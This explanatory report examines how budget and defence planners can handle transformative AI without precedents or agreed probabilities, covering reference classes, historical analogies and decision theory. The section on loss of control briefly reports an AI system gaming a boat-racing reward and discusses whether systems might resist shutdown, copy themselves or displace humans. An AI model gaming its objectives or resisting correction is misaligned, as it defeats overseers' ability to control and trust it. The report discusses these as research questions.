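# Planning for transformative AI without precedents or agreed probabilities

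## The claim and what it means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence, of any design, that changes the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. No AI system has yet had an effect of that size, and specialists disagree about whether or when one will. Some planners and commentators argue that because transformative AI has no precedent, nobody can give it a defensible probability, and ordinary planning tools cannot handle it. The argument matters most to organisations that commit money years ahead.

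Two organisations of that kind published ten-year figures in early 2026. One is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that projects the US federal budget for Congress. Its main product is a baseline projection, the single path of growth, revenue and spending on which an official plan rests. The projection assumes that current laws generally stay in place. CBO (2026) projects that from 2026 to 2036 the yearly deficit will grow from $1.9 trillion to $3.1 trillion and federal debt will rise from 101 to 120 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the economy will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 on. That includes some benefit from AI, which CBO estimates will leave US output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise have been, as Bove (2026) reported in *Trump’s immigration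 curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*. The estimate fits the 0.1 percentage point that CBO adds to productivity growth for AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank.

The other document is the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program*. Australia plans to spend A$887 billion on defence over the decade to 2035–36, including about A$425 billion for submarines, missiles, bases and other capabilities. Nuclear-powered submarines and their infrastructure account for A$71–96 billion, and the navy expects the first Australian-built one in the early 2040s. AI is one of six priorities for defence innovation. The accelerator that turns new technologies into equipment gets up to A$4.3 billion, about 1 percent of the A$425 billion.

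Both sets of planners had to write down numbers while forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related idea, varied widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, reports that some heads of AI companies expect AGI in the next one to four years, while a large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047. AGI would arrive before the first Australian-built submarine if the early dates are right, and a decade after both plans end if 2047 is right.

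### Two different targets

AGI is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues use nearly the same definition and list several rivals, which also define AGI by what a system can do. Some forecasters set a stricter standard, requiring a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Others define AGI by whether a system can pursue complex goals on its own, or by whether it can do nearly all of the research needed to build its successor.

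The term "transformative AI" classifies AI by its consequences. Sarma and colleagues trace it to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) points out that the term assumes little about the traits an AI system must have, unlike AGI. The bar is also higher than the everyday use of "transformative" suggests. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) ranks the agricultural and industrial revolutions above electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed much of daily life but did not, on their own, change the nature of civilisation as much. An AI industry as important as the electricity industry might therefore not count as transformative.

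Forecasters often quantify the definition, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In CBO's baseline, the economy grows by 1.8 percent a year, which would make it about 20 percent larger after ten years. Growth ten times as fast, at 18 percent a year, would make it more than five times as large. CBO allows for AI to add 1 percent to output by 2036, far less than transformative AI would add by this measure.

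AGI could exist for some time without transforming anything. A company might keep it in-house for legal or strategic reasons, or its customers might take years to reorganise around it. AI could also be transformative without being general. A system that is superb at breaking into computer networks but mediocre at everything else might shift the balance of power.

It helps to distinguish capability, diffusion and social effect. Capability comes first, when a system somewhere, probably inside the company that built it, can do a given task. Diffusion is the spread of that capability into firms, government and daily use. Social effect is a measurable change in productivity, employment or military power. Sarma and colleagues report that American manufacturing took two to four decades after adopting electricity to see sector-wide productivity gains. They doubt that AI must be as slow, because software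 spreads through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and because a capable enough system might help with its own deployment. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

The two planners in the opening case are waiting for different events. Tax revenue and unemployment respond to AI's social effect, so a budget office can learn a good deal by watching the economy. A defence ministry may have to worry as soon as the capability exists, because one laboratory or hostile government with a powerful system can do damage long before the technology's effects appear in productivity statistics. Sarma and colleagues write that participants in wargames RAND ran in 2024 recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought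 they had.

Dean Ball's 2025 Hyperdimensional essay *How I Approach AI Policy* makes a similar distinction for policy. Ball separates "really good LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots) from future systems that could act sensibly over long periods and learn from their own experience. He thinks existing law and institutions can adapt to good language models, with effort, but the future systems might force a country to rethink almost everything. Ball uses "transformative AI" to mean these future systems, whereas this report defines the term by the size of AI's effects. Under either definition, a sound plan for better chatbots may not work for transformative AI.

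### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People who call transformative AI "unquantifiable" may have any of several situations in mind, and the literature on decisions has separate names for them.

Risk is a situation in which the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known well enough to calculate with. An insurer that covers a hundred thousand similar houses against fire knows from past claims roughly how many will burn, and can set its premiums accordingly, even though it doesn't know which ones.

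Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, describes situations in which the possible outcomes can be listed but no probabilities can be assigned to them. For example, a couple might buy a flat next to an empty plot whose owner could build a tower, build a school or leave it empty, and have no basis for estimating the odds of each.

A group faces deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, which model to use, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. Suppose three siblings inherit a house on an eroding cliff. One trusts the council's erosion map, another trusts a neighbour who has watched the cliff for forty years, and the third would keep the house for its memories even if it had only ten years left. Each may have a clear view, but they still cannot settle on one calculation.

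Ignorance goes further than Knightian uncertainty because people don't know what some of the possible outcomes are, let alone how probable they are. A parent who posted family photographs on a public website in 2005, for example, could hardly have listed their use in training face-recognition software among the risks.

Transformative AI probably involves all of these except plain risk, and it matters which one a planner has evidence for. People most often cite the fact that experts disagree by decades. This establishes deep uncertainty but not, by itself, Knightian uncertainty, since the researchers in the survey did give dates and odds, but did not agree on them. Some of the spread also comes from differing definitions. Sarma and colleagues add that definitions explain only part of it, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very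 different conclusions about AI timelines. A defender of Knightian uncertainty can argue that if informed people with the same data disagree by decades, perhaps none of their estimates is well supported. That suspicion is reasonable, but showing that no probability is possible takes further argument.

### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Transformative AI has no precedent.
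2. Without a precedent, no probability for it is defensible.
3. Standard planning tools need such probabilities.
4. So planners should treat transformative AI as unquantifiable.

Premise 1 has respectable support. Sarma and colleagues call AGI unprecedented and say that historical analogies are therefore of limited value. Yet a chapter later they use electrification, with caveats, as a guide to how slowly AI might spread. The definition of transformative AI also relies on a comparison with the industrial revolution, which nobody could make if nothing in the past resembled transformative AI in any respect. So premise 1 needs to specify what is new about AI: the technology, the speed, the size of the effect, or the possibility that machines replace human judgement in every area.

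The important word in premise 2 is "defensible". Anyone can produce a subjective probability, a number expressing their own degree of belief. Ball makes a guess of this sort when he expects his future systems between 2029 and 2035, and he says he would not be surprised to be wrong in either direction. The premise has to mean that nobody can justify such a number to someone who does not already share it, or at least not well enough to spend public money on. It also has to rule out ranges, because a planner who cannot defend "20 percent" may still be able to defend "more than 1 percent and less than 90", which is enough for some decisions.

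A simple calculation illustrates premise 3. Suppose a protective measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion. On average, it pays for itself only if the chance of the loss is above 5 percent. Without any view on whether the chance is above or below 5 percent, we can't tell whether the measure is worth its cost. Much of cost-benefit analysis depends on probabilities in the same way.

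Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is ambiguous. The premises show, at most, that certain tools will not work on transformative AI in their usual form, and they concern only its probability. A planner can often estimate the size of its consequences separately, by assuming that it happens. Budget offices routinely do this for smaller events. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* estimates that four departures from the agency's economic forecast would each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to a cumulative ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion. Such estimates don't require anyone to say how likely each case is. Economic growth of 18 percent a year might well break the models that CBO uses, but that would be a problem with the models rather than with a missing probability.

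### Three readings of the conclusion

"Treat it as unquantifiable" could mean leaving transformative AI out of the plan, mentioning it without numbers, or planning for it using scenarios (descriptions of possible futures used to test a plan) without assigning them probabilities. The budget office and the defence ministry would use their money differently under each interpretation.

Suppose planners leave transformative AI out. CBO keeps its 1.8 percent growth rate and its debt path, and gives Congress no other projection. Australia commits its A$425 billion as if the next decade will bring better drones and software but nothing more unusual. This fits badly with premise 2. Planners who spend nothing on a possibility are treating it as they would an event with zero or negligible probability, and if no probability is defensible, neither of those is. A planner can answer that the plan is conditional,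 as CBO's baseline is on current law, and does not apply if transformative AI arrives. That answer is honest and would be worth printing on the plan's cover, but it does not change where the money goes.

A plan can mention transformative AI in a paragraph without changing any spending. CBO already does something close to this for AI in general. Bove reports that its outlook lists growth from AI among the key uncertainties in the forecast. A warning of this kind takes some staff time to write, and it gives a legislator a reason to ask for more than a warning.

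Scenarios can change how governments spend money. The budget office might work through one future in which output multiplies, and another in which output grows while wages, and the taxes on them, shrink. (Bove points out that AI pays no taxes.) Congress would then know which parts of the tax system depend most on people having jobs, and could decide to pay for a faster way of delivering unemployment benefits before anyone needs it. The defence ministry might suppose that by 2030 a rival has an AI system that can get into most military networks. It would ask which of its purchases would still work in that world and which orders it could still change. It might then shift 1 percent of the capability budget (an invented figure, equal to a little over A$4 billion) into stronger networks and an uncommitted reserve. The Australian plan already has room for such a shift, because it keeps some later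 funding flexible for purchases the department can't yet specify, and the government revises the whole programme every two years.

People who accept scenarios still disagree about how much to spend on them. Ball wants what critics of the US government's AI Action Plan called a "no regrets" policy, meaning measures that are useful given what is known about current language models, whether or not transformative AI arrives. He will not recommend a costly policy based on a breakthrough that has not happened, because regulation tends to lock in the assumptions of the people who wrote it. In the Australian case, he could support paying for stronger networks, which also keep out today's hackers, but would probably oppose a large reserve that makes sense only if AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues go further and want agencies to prepare response options for short timelines now, much as military planners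 prepare for a war over Taiwan even where they think it unlikely. They also want agencies to decide in advance which observable events should make them reconsider.

Neither position requires an agreed probability, but likelihood still matters. Sarma and colleagues tell planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, and "plausible" is a rough judgement about likelihood. A ministry that spends A$4 billion preparing for one scenario and nothing on another has ranked them in some way, and it will have to explain that ranking to people who wanted the money for something else.

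## Whether transformative AI lacks a precedent

A planner who has to rank scenarios by plausibility usually starts by looking for similar past cases. According to Premise 1, there are none for transformative AI. Whether that is right depends on how similar a past case has to be to count as a precedent.

### How past cases give a frequency

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that Maria, a new customer, will have a car accident this year. Of its 10,000 customers in her city, 400 had an accident last year, which gives 4 percent. Of the 1,000 who are under 25, like Maria, 50 had accidents, which gives 5 percent. Of the 50 who are under 25 and drive the same model of car as Maria, 3 had accidents, which gives 6 percent, though one fewer accident would have made it 4 percent.

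Maria belongs to all three groups, and none of the figures is wrong. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data alone do not determine which class to use. A narrower class contains fewer people, but they are more similar to Maria.

Philosophers have usually treated this as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also troubles the rival accounts, including the one that treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Someone who says "7 percent" about Maria as a matter of personal conviction seems to have avoided choosing a class. Hájek replies that an account this permissive gives nobody a reason to act on the number. If the number must instead be based on evidence, the person has to say which facts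 about Maria matter, which again means choosing a class.

This removes an easy defence of premise 1. The lack of a uniquely correct reference class doesn't show that AI is special, because Maria has none either. The insurer does have one advantage, because it makes thousands of predictions like this one, whereas transformative AI is an individual case. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case.

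### Degrees of similarity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University place events on a spectrum in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An event's position depends on how closely the process behind it resembles the process behind past events. Coin tosses are at one end, where past experience is a highly reliable guide. Car accidents come next. Estimates of a driver's risk might vary by 20 percent depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurance company.

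Geopolitical events can lack a close precedent. When Greece looked as if it might leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever left. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, thinks such a case still has usable reference classes: failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much further from any precedent, but they call the difference "a matter of degree, not kind".

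That remark changes premise 1 from "there is no precedent" to "the precedents are too distant to be useful", which may be true for some questions and not others. Narayanan and Kapoor argued against using probabilities of extinction from AI in public policy. They rejected animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, because none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They do rely on history when they ask how fast AI will change the economy, which is consistent because the two questions are at different points on their spectrum.

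A useful estimate does not always need an exact precedent. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, and can extend that relationship to larger impacts. The method works because small and large asteroids obey the same physics. Nobody has found a similar relationship for extrapolating from small AI events to large ones.

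### Electricity

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly tend to compare it with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor do so in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean minor. Both are general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy. They expect AI to take decades to have its full effect, because companies must first turn new methods into products, people must learn to use those products, and organisations must restructure around them.

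Their main evidence is Paul David's history of electrification, which explains why the productivity gains took decades. Factory owners gained little by putting electric motors into existing factories. The gains came when they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

This supports the view that organisations, more than machines, set the pace. It is less clear that adopting AI requires so much rebuilding. The AI Futures Project, a California research group best known for a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts within a few years, makes this objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper, co-authored by the writer and doctor Scott Alexander, argues that AI is general enough, and similar enough to a person, to fit into existing work. A lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal, with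 or without her firm's approval. On this view, the most aggressive users will set the speed of adoption, so cautious hospitals and courts are poor guides to it.

In a separate objection, *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as past technologies. This is right, because a technology that will take forty years to change the economy may look much the same in its second year as one that will take ten. And if electricity ranks below the agricultural and industrial revolutions, it is a precedent for something smaller than transformative AI.

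### The agricultural and industrial revolutions

The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the only precedents of the right size, because transformative AI is defined by comparison with them. Before the industrial revolution, the world economy took centuries to double. At the growth rate the Congressional Budget Office projects, the US economy would double in about 39 years.

History therefore shows that growth rates can change greatly and stay changed. A budget office that projects growth from the past half-century is also choosing a reference class, and that period contains no such change.

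Estimating a frequency from two cases is much harder. Farming began a little over 10,000 years ago, so there have been two revolutions in about 1,000 decades, or 0.2 percent per decade. Counting only from 1760, on the grounds that earlier societies had no organised industry or research, gives one revolution in 27 decades, or nearly 4 percent per decade. But that period begins with the event being counted, and starting a generation or two later would give zero. All three figures come from the same history, without any information about AI.

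Farming spread over thousands of years and industry over several generations, so neither shows that an economy can change this much within the span of a ten-year plan. The two transitions are more useful as guides to the kind of disruption that might follow. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the industrial revolution brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and inequality, and that socialism rose in response. They also think that someone living at its start could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

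### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a sudden jump. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, while the heaviest conventional bombs of the war weighed about ten tons. A planner in 1940 who extrapolated from the bombs of the previous decade would have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. This proves that such jumps can happen, but not how often they do, because that would require counting all the weapons that improved slowly as well.

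*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the nuclear case applies to AGI. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, thinks nuclear weapons will limit what AGI can do for a country's military. Even a state with AGI could not count on destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, because it could not test the plan realistically and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off computer networks. In that case, AI might change the balance of power a great deal without allowing one nuclear state to invade another. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

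The analogy is weaker as a guide to arms control. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, note that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that inspectors can observe. Military and civilian AI are often the same software, so inspectors verifying an AI treaty would need extensive access to a government's military and commercial secrets.

Leaving military AI aside, Narayanan and Kapoor think the right precedent for AI accidents is nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a country with an unsafe reactor suffers much of the harm itself. Public backlash also held the industry back. A defence ministry and an energy regulator could therefore both cite "the nuclear precedent" and draw opposite lessons about whether governments will compromise on safety.

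### One species displacing another

People who fear losing control of AI sometimes compare it to a more intelligent species. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure the intelligence of different species on a single scale. They also think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence in this comparison. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors because they have better knowledge and tools, though their bodies and brains have changed little. AI could add to that power as earlier tools did.

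The AI Futures Project replies that "size" is hard to define too. Whether a long thin snake is larger than a person depends on the measure, but a jumbo jet is larger than both. In the same way, Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew. This answers the complaint about measurement, but it does not show that a large enough gap in intelligence leads to displacement when one side designs, trains and pays for the other.

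The human fossil record is also hard to use for estimating how often one species displaces another. Some early human species probably evolved into their successors rather than being displaced by them. Where two species lived at the same time, they competed for food and territory, and neither had built the other, whereas humans build AI. The comparison is a reason to take the possibility of displacement seriously, but it helps little in estimating its probability.

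### The base-rate duel

Alexander had already shown in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that such comparisons can lead to very different conclusions. The post responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology. Cowen had called extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and wanted society to press ahead. Alexander tried to work out what argument could justify pressing ahead on the basis of that uncertainty.

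One candidate was an argument from base rates, or how often a type of event happens. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture and none has killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0 percent. Alexander constructed a rival argument in which a human or prehuman species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times and the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, so the base rate is about 100 percent.

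Alexander did not believe the second figure, and his own estimate was 33 percent. He argued that either side can choose the reference class that suits it, which some of his readers call "reference class tennis". Anyone who prefers one class needs an argument for it, and Cowen had not given one. Alexander also imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. No base rate exists for that either, yet few people would conclude that it was nothing to worry about.

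Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If every major invention had carried a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred of them. Surviving that many is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size, and weaker still because nobody would be around to record a failure. The dozen successor species have the problems already described, and Alexander picked them to make a point.

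Still, a planner does not have to treat the two classes as equally good, and can ask why the cases in each turned out as they did. Past inventions did not pursue goals of their own, and people could usually stop using one that proved too dangerous. Species that displaced others reproduced and competed for the same resources. Researchers can test how far a given AI system shares these features, for example whether it resists being switched off or can copy itself without help. The results would show which comparison deserves more weight, but they would not justify an estimate of 0 or 100 percent.

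### Which parts have usable precedents

Most of these disputes treat transformative AI as one event. A planner can also divide it into parts, some of which have much better precedents than others.

*Computing investment* has the best precedents. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, compares the spending on data centres with the railways of the 1840s, the electrical grid of the 1900s and the fibre-optic networks of the 1990s. Investors in all three built too much too soon, but the infrastructure supported decades of later growth. Less may survive this time because AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railway embankments, although new power stations and transmission lines should last. These cases are a good reason for a budget office to model a crash in AI investment, which could happen whether or not the technology eventually succeeds.

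*Adoption speed* also has usable precedents, although people disagree about what to measure. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, and a computer cost much more to try. In a later guide in AI as Normal Technology, they dismiss the famous figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in two months as a count of curious early adopters, and say that the number had apparently only doubled a year later.

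The figures for doctors show the same disagreement. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. "Clinical decisions" can range from checking a dose to choosing a treatment. Better surveys could settle much of this disagreement, so adoption speed is an ordinary, though difficult, forecasting problem.

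For *labour displacement*, there are good precedents for single occupations but poor ones for the whole economy. Machines have taken over one manual task after another since the industrial revolution, and people have moved into work the machines could not do, including running and monitoring them. Forecasters often underestimate how much of a job is left for people to do. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI would replace radiologists, yet the Mayo Clinic went on to hire 55 percent more of them. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.

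All these workers lived in an economy where people could still do many things better than machines. AGI would end that advantage for most cognitive work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into specifying tasks for AI and supervising it, as factory workers moved into running machines. That may happen, but the factory workers' experience is weak evidence for it, because their machines could not supervise one another.

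*Arms competition* includes races between companies and races between states. Companies have often competed by cutting corners on safety, in industries such as steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these races ended once regulators made companies bear the cost of accidents. They also cite self-driving cars, where the careful company, Waymo, outlasted the more aggressive Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. Their counterexample is social media, where harm was hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow. Regulators therefore have a body of cases to learn from, and the main question is whether people will be able to trace AI's harms to their source. Governments have far fewer precedents for a race between states, and the nuclear arms race is only partly comparable to one over AI.

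*Loss of control* has the weakest precedents. AI systems have pursued the wrong goal in small cases. One system playing a boat-racing game learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. Such cases show that designers can fail to specify what they want, but they are little evidence of whether a much more capable system could escape correction. Self-improvement is even newer. The journalist Derek Thompson writes that cars changed the world without turning themselves into fighter jets, and that a technology able to improve itself would have no precedent in history.

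Precedents for adoption and investment may be less reliable if AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and argues that the resulting systems could help remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, because many of those obstacles lie outside the technology, in laws, organisations and the time it takes to run experiments on people. They acknowledge in their AI as Normal Technology guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins improving itself. O'Reilly argues that if AGI is a sharp break in economic history, comparisons with electricity and the internet will mislead. A planner who uses the electric factory to predict adoption, or the fibre-optic boom to predict investment, is therefore assuming that AI will not greatly speed up its own development. That assumption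 may be right, but no past case shows how likely it is.

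## Probability for events that have never happened

Past cases do not settle the probability of transformative AI. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that nobody can defend any probability for it without a precedent. Economists and philosophers have argued about claims of this kind for a century, and much of their disagreement is about what a probability is.

### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) set out to explain why businesses make profits. A company can plan for losses if it knows how probable they are. A bottle maker that knows 2 percent of its bottles will crack adds the cost to its price, as it does with the cost of sand. Its competitors do the same, so cracked bottles bring nobody a profit. Profits come from changes that businesses failed to anticipate. Knight used "risk" for the measurable kind of uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable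 kind. He thought that people facing the unmeasurable kind still have partial knowledge and act on opinions, some better founded than others.

Keynes (1937) made a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment*. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. But he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the date when a new invention becomes obsolete.

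Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, trust that current prices reflect what is coming, or copy everyone else. He expected these habits to fail suddenly, because so little evidence supports them.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024) that Knightian uncertainty is real, contrary to a standard view in economics, and that it may apply to some of the problems AI raises.

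### Ramsey and Savage

The standard view began with the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who thought of a probability as the strength of a person's belief, which shows in what the person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* recounts how he rejected Keynes's earlier account of probability as an objective relation between propositions.

Suppose a hiker at a crossroads thinks she has probably chosen the right road. A mistake would delay her by two hours, and she could find out for certain by crossing a field to ask a farmer. If she would walk for up to 30 minutes to ask him, but no longer, she is treating the chance of a mistake as 30 in 120, or 25 percent. Ramsey used a similar crossroads example, according to *The Next Swan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

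The same method works for an event without precedent. An interviewer can offer someone a choice between $100 if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She might prefer the bet on AI if only one ball is red, but prefer the urn if 60 are. If she switches at 15 red balls, her subjective probability for transformative AI by 2036 is 15 percent.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave this idea its most complete form. According to the University of St Andrews biography of him, he started from six axioms about rational choice and derived both a numerical probability and a measure of how much a person values each outcome. Anyone whose choices satisfy the axioms acts as if she had assigned a probability to every relevant event and then picked the option with the best average result.

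Bets also show why a person's probabilities should be consistent. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AGI will arrive by 2036 and a 70 percent chance that it won't. She will pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives by then, and $70 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets collects $110 and pays out $100, whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If her two probabilities added up to only 90 percent, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for $90 and collect $100. Alice avoids a certain loss only if her probabilities add up to exactly 100 percent.

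Alice can make her beliefs consistent by moving to 40 and 60 percent, but 1 and 99 or 95 and 5 would be just as consistent. The economist Ken Binmore stresses in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that Savage's theory requires a person's bets to be consistent with each other but does not require her beliefs to be accurate, so a roulette player who feels lucky can satisfy every axiom.

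Binmore separates subjective probabilities, which may differ from person to person, from logical probabilities, which measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim and are therefore the same for everyone. Premise 2 concerns the logical kind, or something close to it, since a planner must be able to justify the number to others. Ramsey and Savage showed that Alice can have a probability for anything, but not that anyone else should adopt it. Binmore doubts that a workable theory of logical probability is possible.

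The philosopher Jon Elster similarly wrote that a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asked whether anyone would consider acting on it.

### Small worlds

Binmore quotes Savage as calling it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his own theory outside what Savage called a small world. *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore, 2007) explains the term with two proverbs that Savage used: in a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world you can cross some bridges only when you come to them.

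The restriction matters because nobody starts out with consistent beliefs. Alice begins with gut feelings and tests them by imagining each piece of information she might receive and asking what she would then believe. If her answers conflict, she revises them and tries again. Savage did this himself after the French economist Maurice Allais showed him that his choices between gambles were inconsistent. Binmore argues that the axioms apply only once a person has finished revising, which is feasible in a card game but impossible in scientific research. Isaac Newton, for example, could not have prepared for evidence that a photon can be in two places at once.

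Suppose Alice assigns a 40 percent probability to AGI by 2036. A bet on this has only two outcomes, but to check her probability in Savage's way, she would have to decide now how she would respond to any discovery about AI in the next ten years, including discoveries that nobody yet has the concepts to describe. A ministry has a harder task because it must also list what might happen after AGI arrives.

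The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, make this kind of criticism of much of economics and finance in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. They want decision makers to ask "what is going on here?" before using probabilities. Savage's son criticised the book in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), pointing out that his father had himself framed the issue with the two proverbs.

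Binmore accepts some uses of probability in a large world. He thinks Savage's theory is arguably as good a modelling tool as any other, and objects only to the claim that it is the one rational way to decide. He also does not object to a statistician who defends a starting probability by showing that similar ones have worked well in similar cases. This is a usable standard for calling a probability "defensible". For AI, meeting it would require a record of how earlier forecasts made by the same method turned out.

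### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which sensible people seem to have no single probability for an event. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball.

Given a choice between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black, most people choose red. Given a choice between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow, most people choose black or yellow.

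Under Savage's theory, a person who bets on red rather than black must think red is more likely. A person who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think black is more likely, because a yellow ball pays the same in either bet. These beliefs contradict each other, so no probability for black explains the usual pair of choices.

The usual choices are easy to explain if people prefer odds they know. They know that 30 of the 90 balls are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, but the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60. Treating every mixture as equally likely gives black a one in three chance, the same as red, and hides the fact that only red's chance is known. Followers of Savage regard the usual choices as a mistake that people should correct on reflection, as Savage corrected his own choices in Allais's gambles. Ellsberg thought that many people would reflect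 and stand by their choices.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities, used when no single number is justified. In Ellsberg's urn, a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions, so the probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3 and the probability of drawing black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Suppose each bet pays $100 if it wins, and a cautious person values it at the lowest average payout its range allows. Red is then worth $33 and black nothing. "Red or yellow" is worth $33, because there may be no yellow balls, and "black or yellow" is worth $67. She therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as most people do, without contradicting herself.

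Alice could likewise say that the chance of AGI by 2036 is between 10 and 80 percent. She would pay up to $10 for the $100 ticket and would not sell one for less than $80. Between those prices, she would not trade. The Dutch book argument assumed that she would take one side of any bet, which Binmore calls a very strong assumption. He wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by it.

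The earlier $1 billion measure against a $20 billion loss breaks even when the chance of the loss is 5 percent. If the chance is between 10 and 80 percent, the measure is worth buying at every point in the range. If it is between 1 and 90 percent, the measure may or may not be worth buying, so the planner needs another rule, perhaps one that uses no probabilities.

The philosopher Adam Elga objected in 2010 that probability ranges permit inconsistent choices. Suppose someone offers Alice a bet in which she loses $10 if AGI arrives by 2036 and wins $15 if it doesn't. At 80 percent, the top of her range, she would lose $5 on average, so she may refuse. She is then offered the reverse bet, in which she wins $15 if AGI arrives by 2036 and loses $10 if it doesn't. At 10 percent, the bottom of her range, she would lose $7.50 on average, so she may refuse again. Yet the two bets together would have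 paid her $5 whatever happened. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because the first bet makes money on average at any probability below 60 percent, and the second does at any probability above 40 percent.

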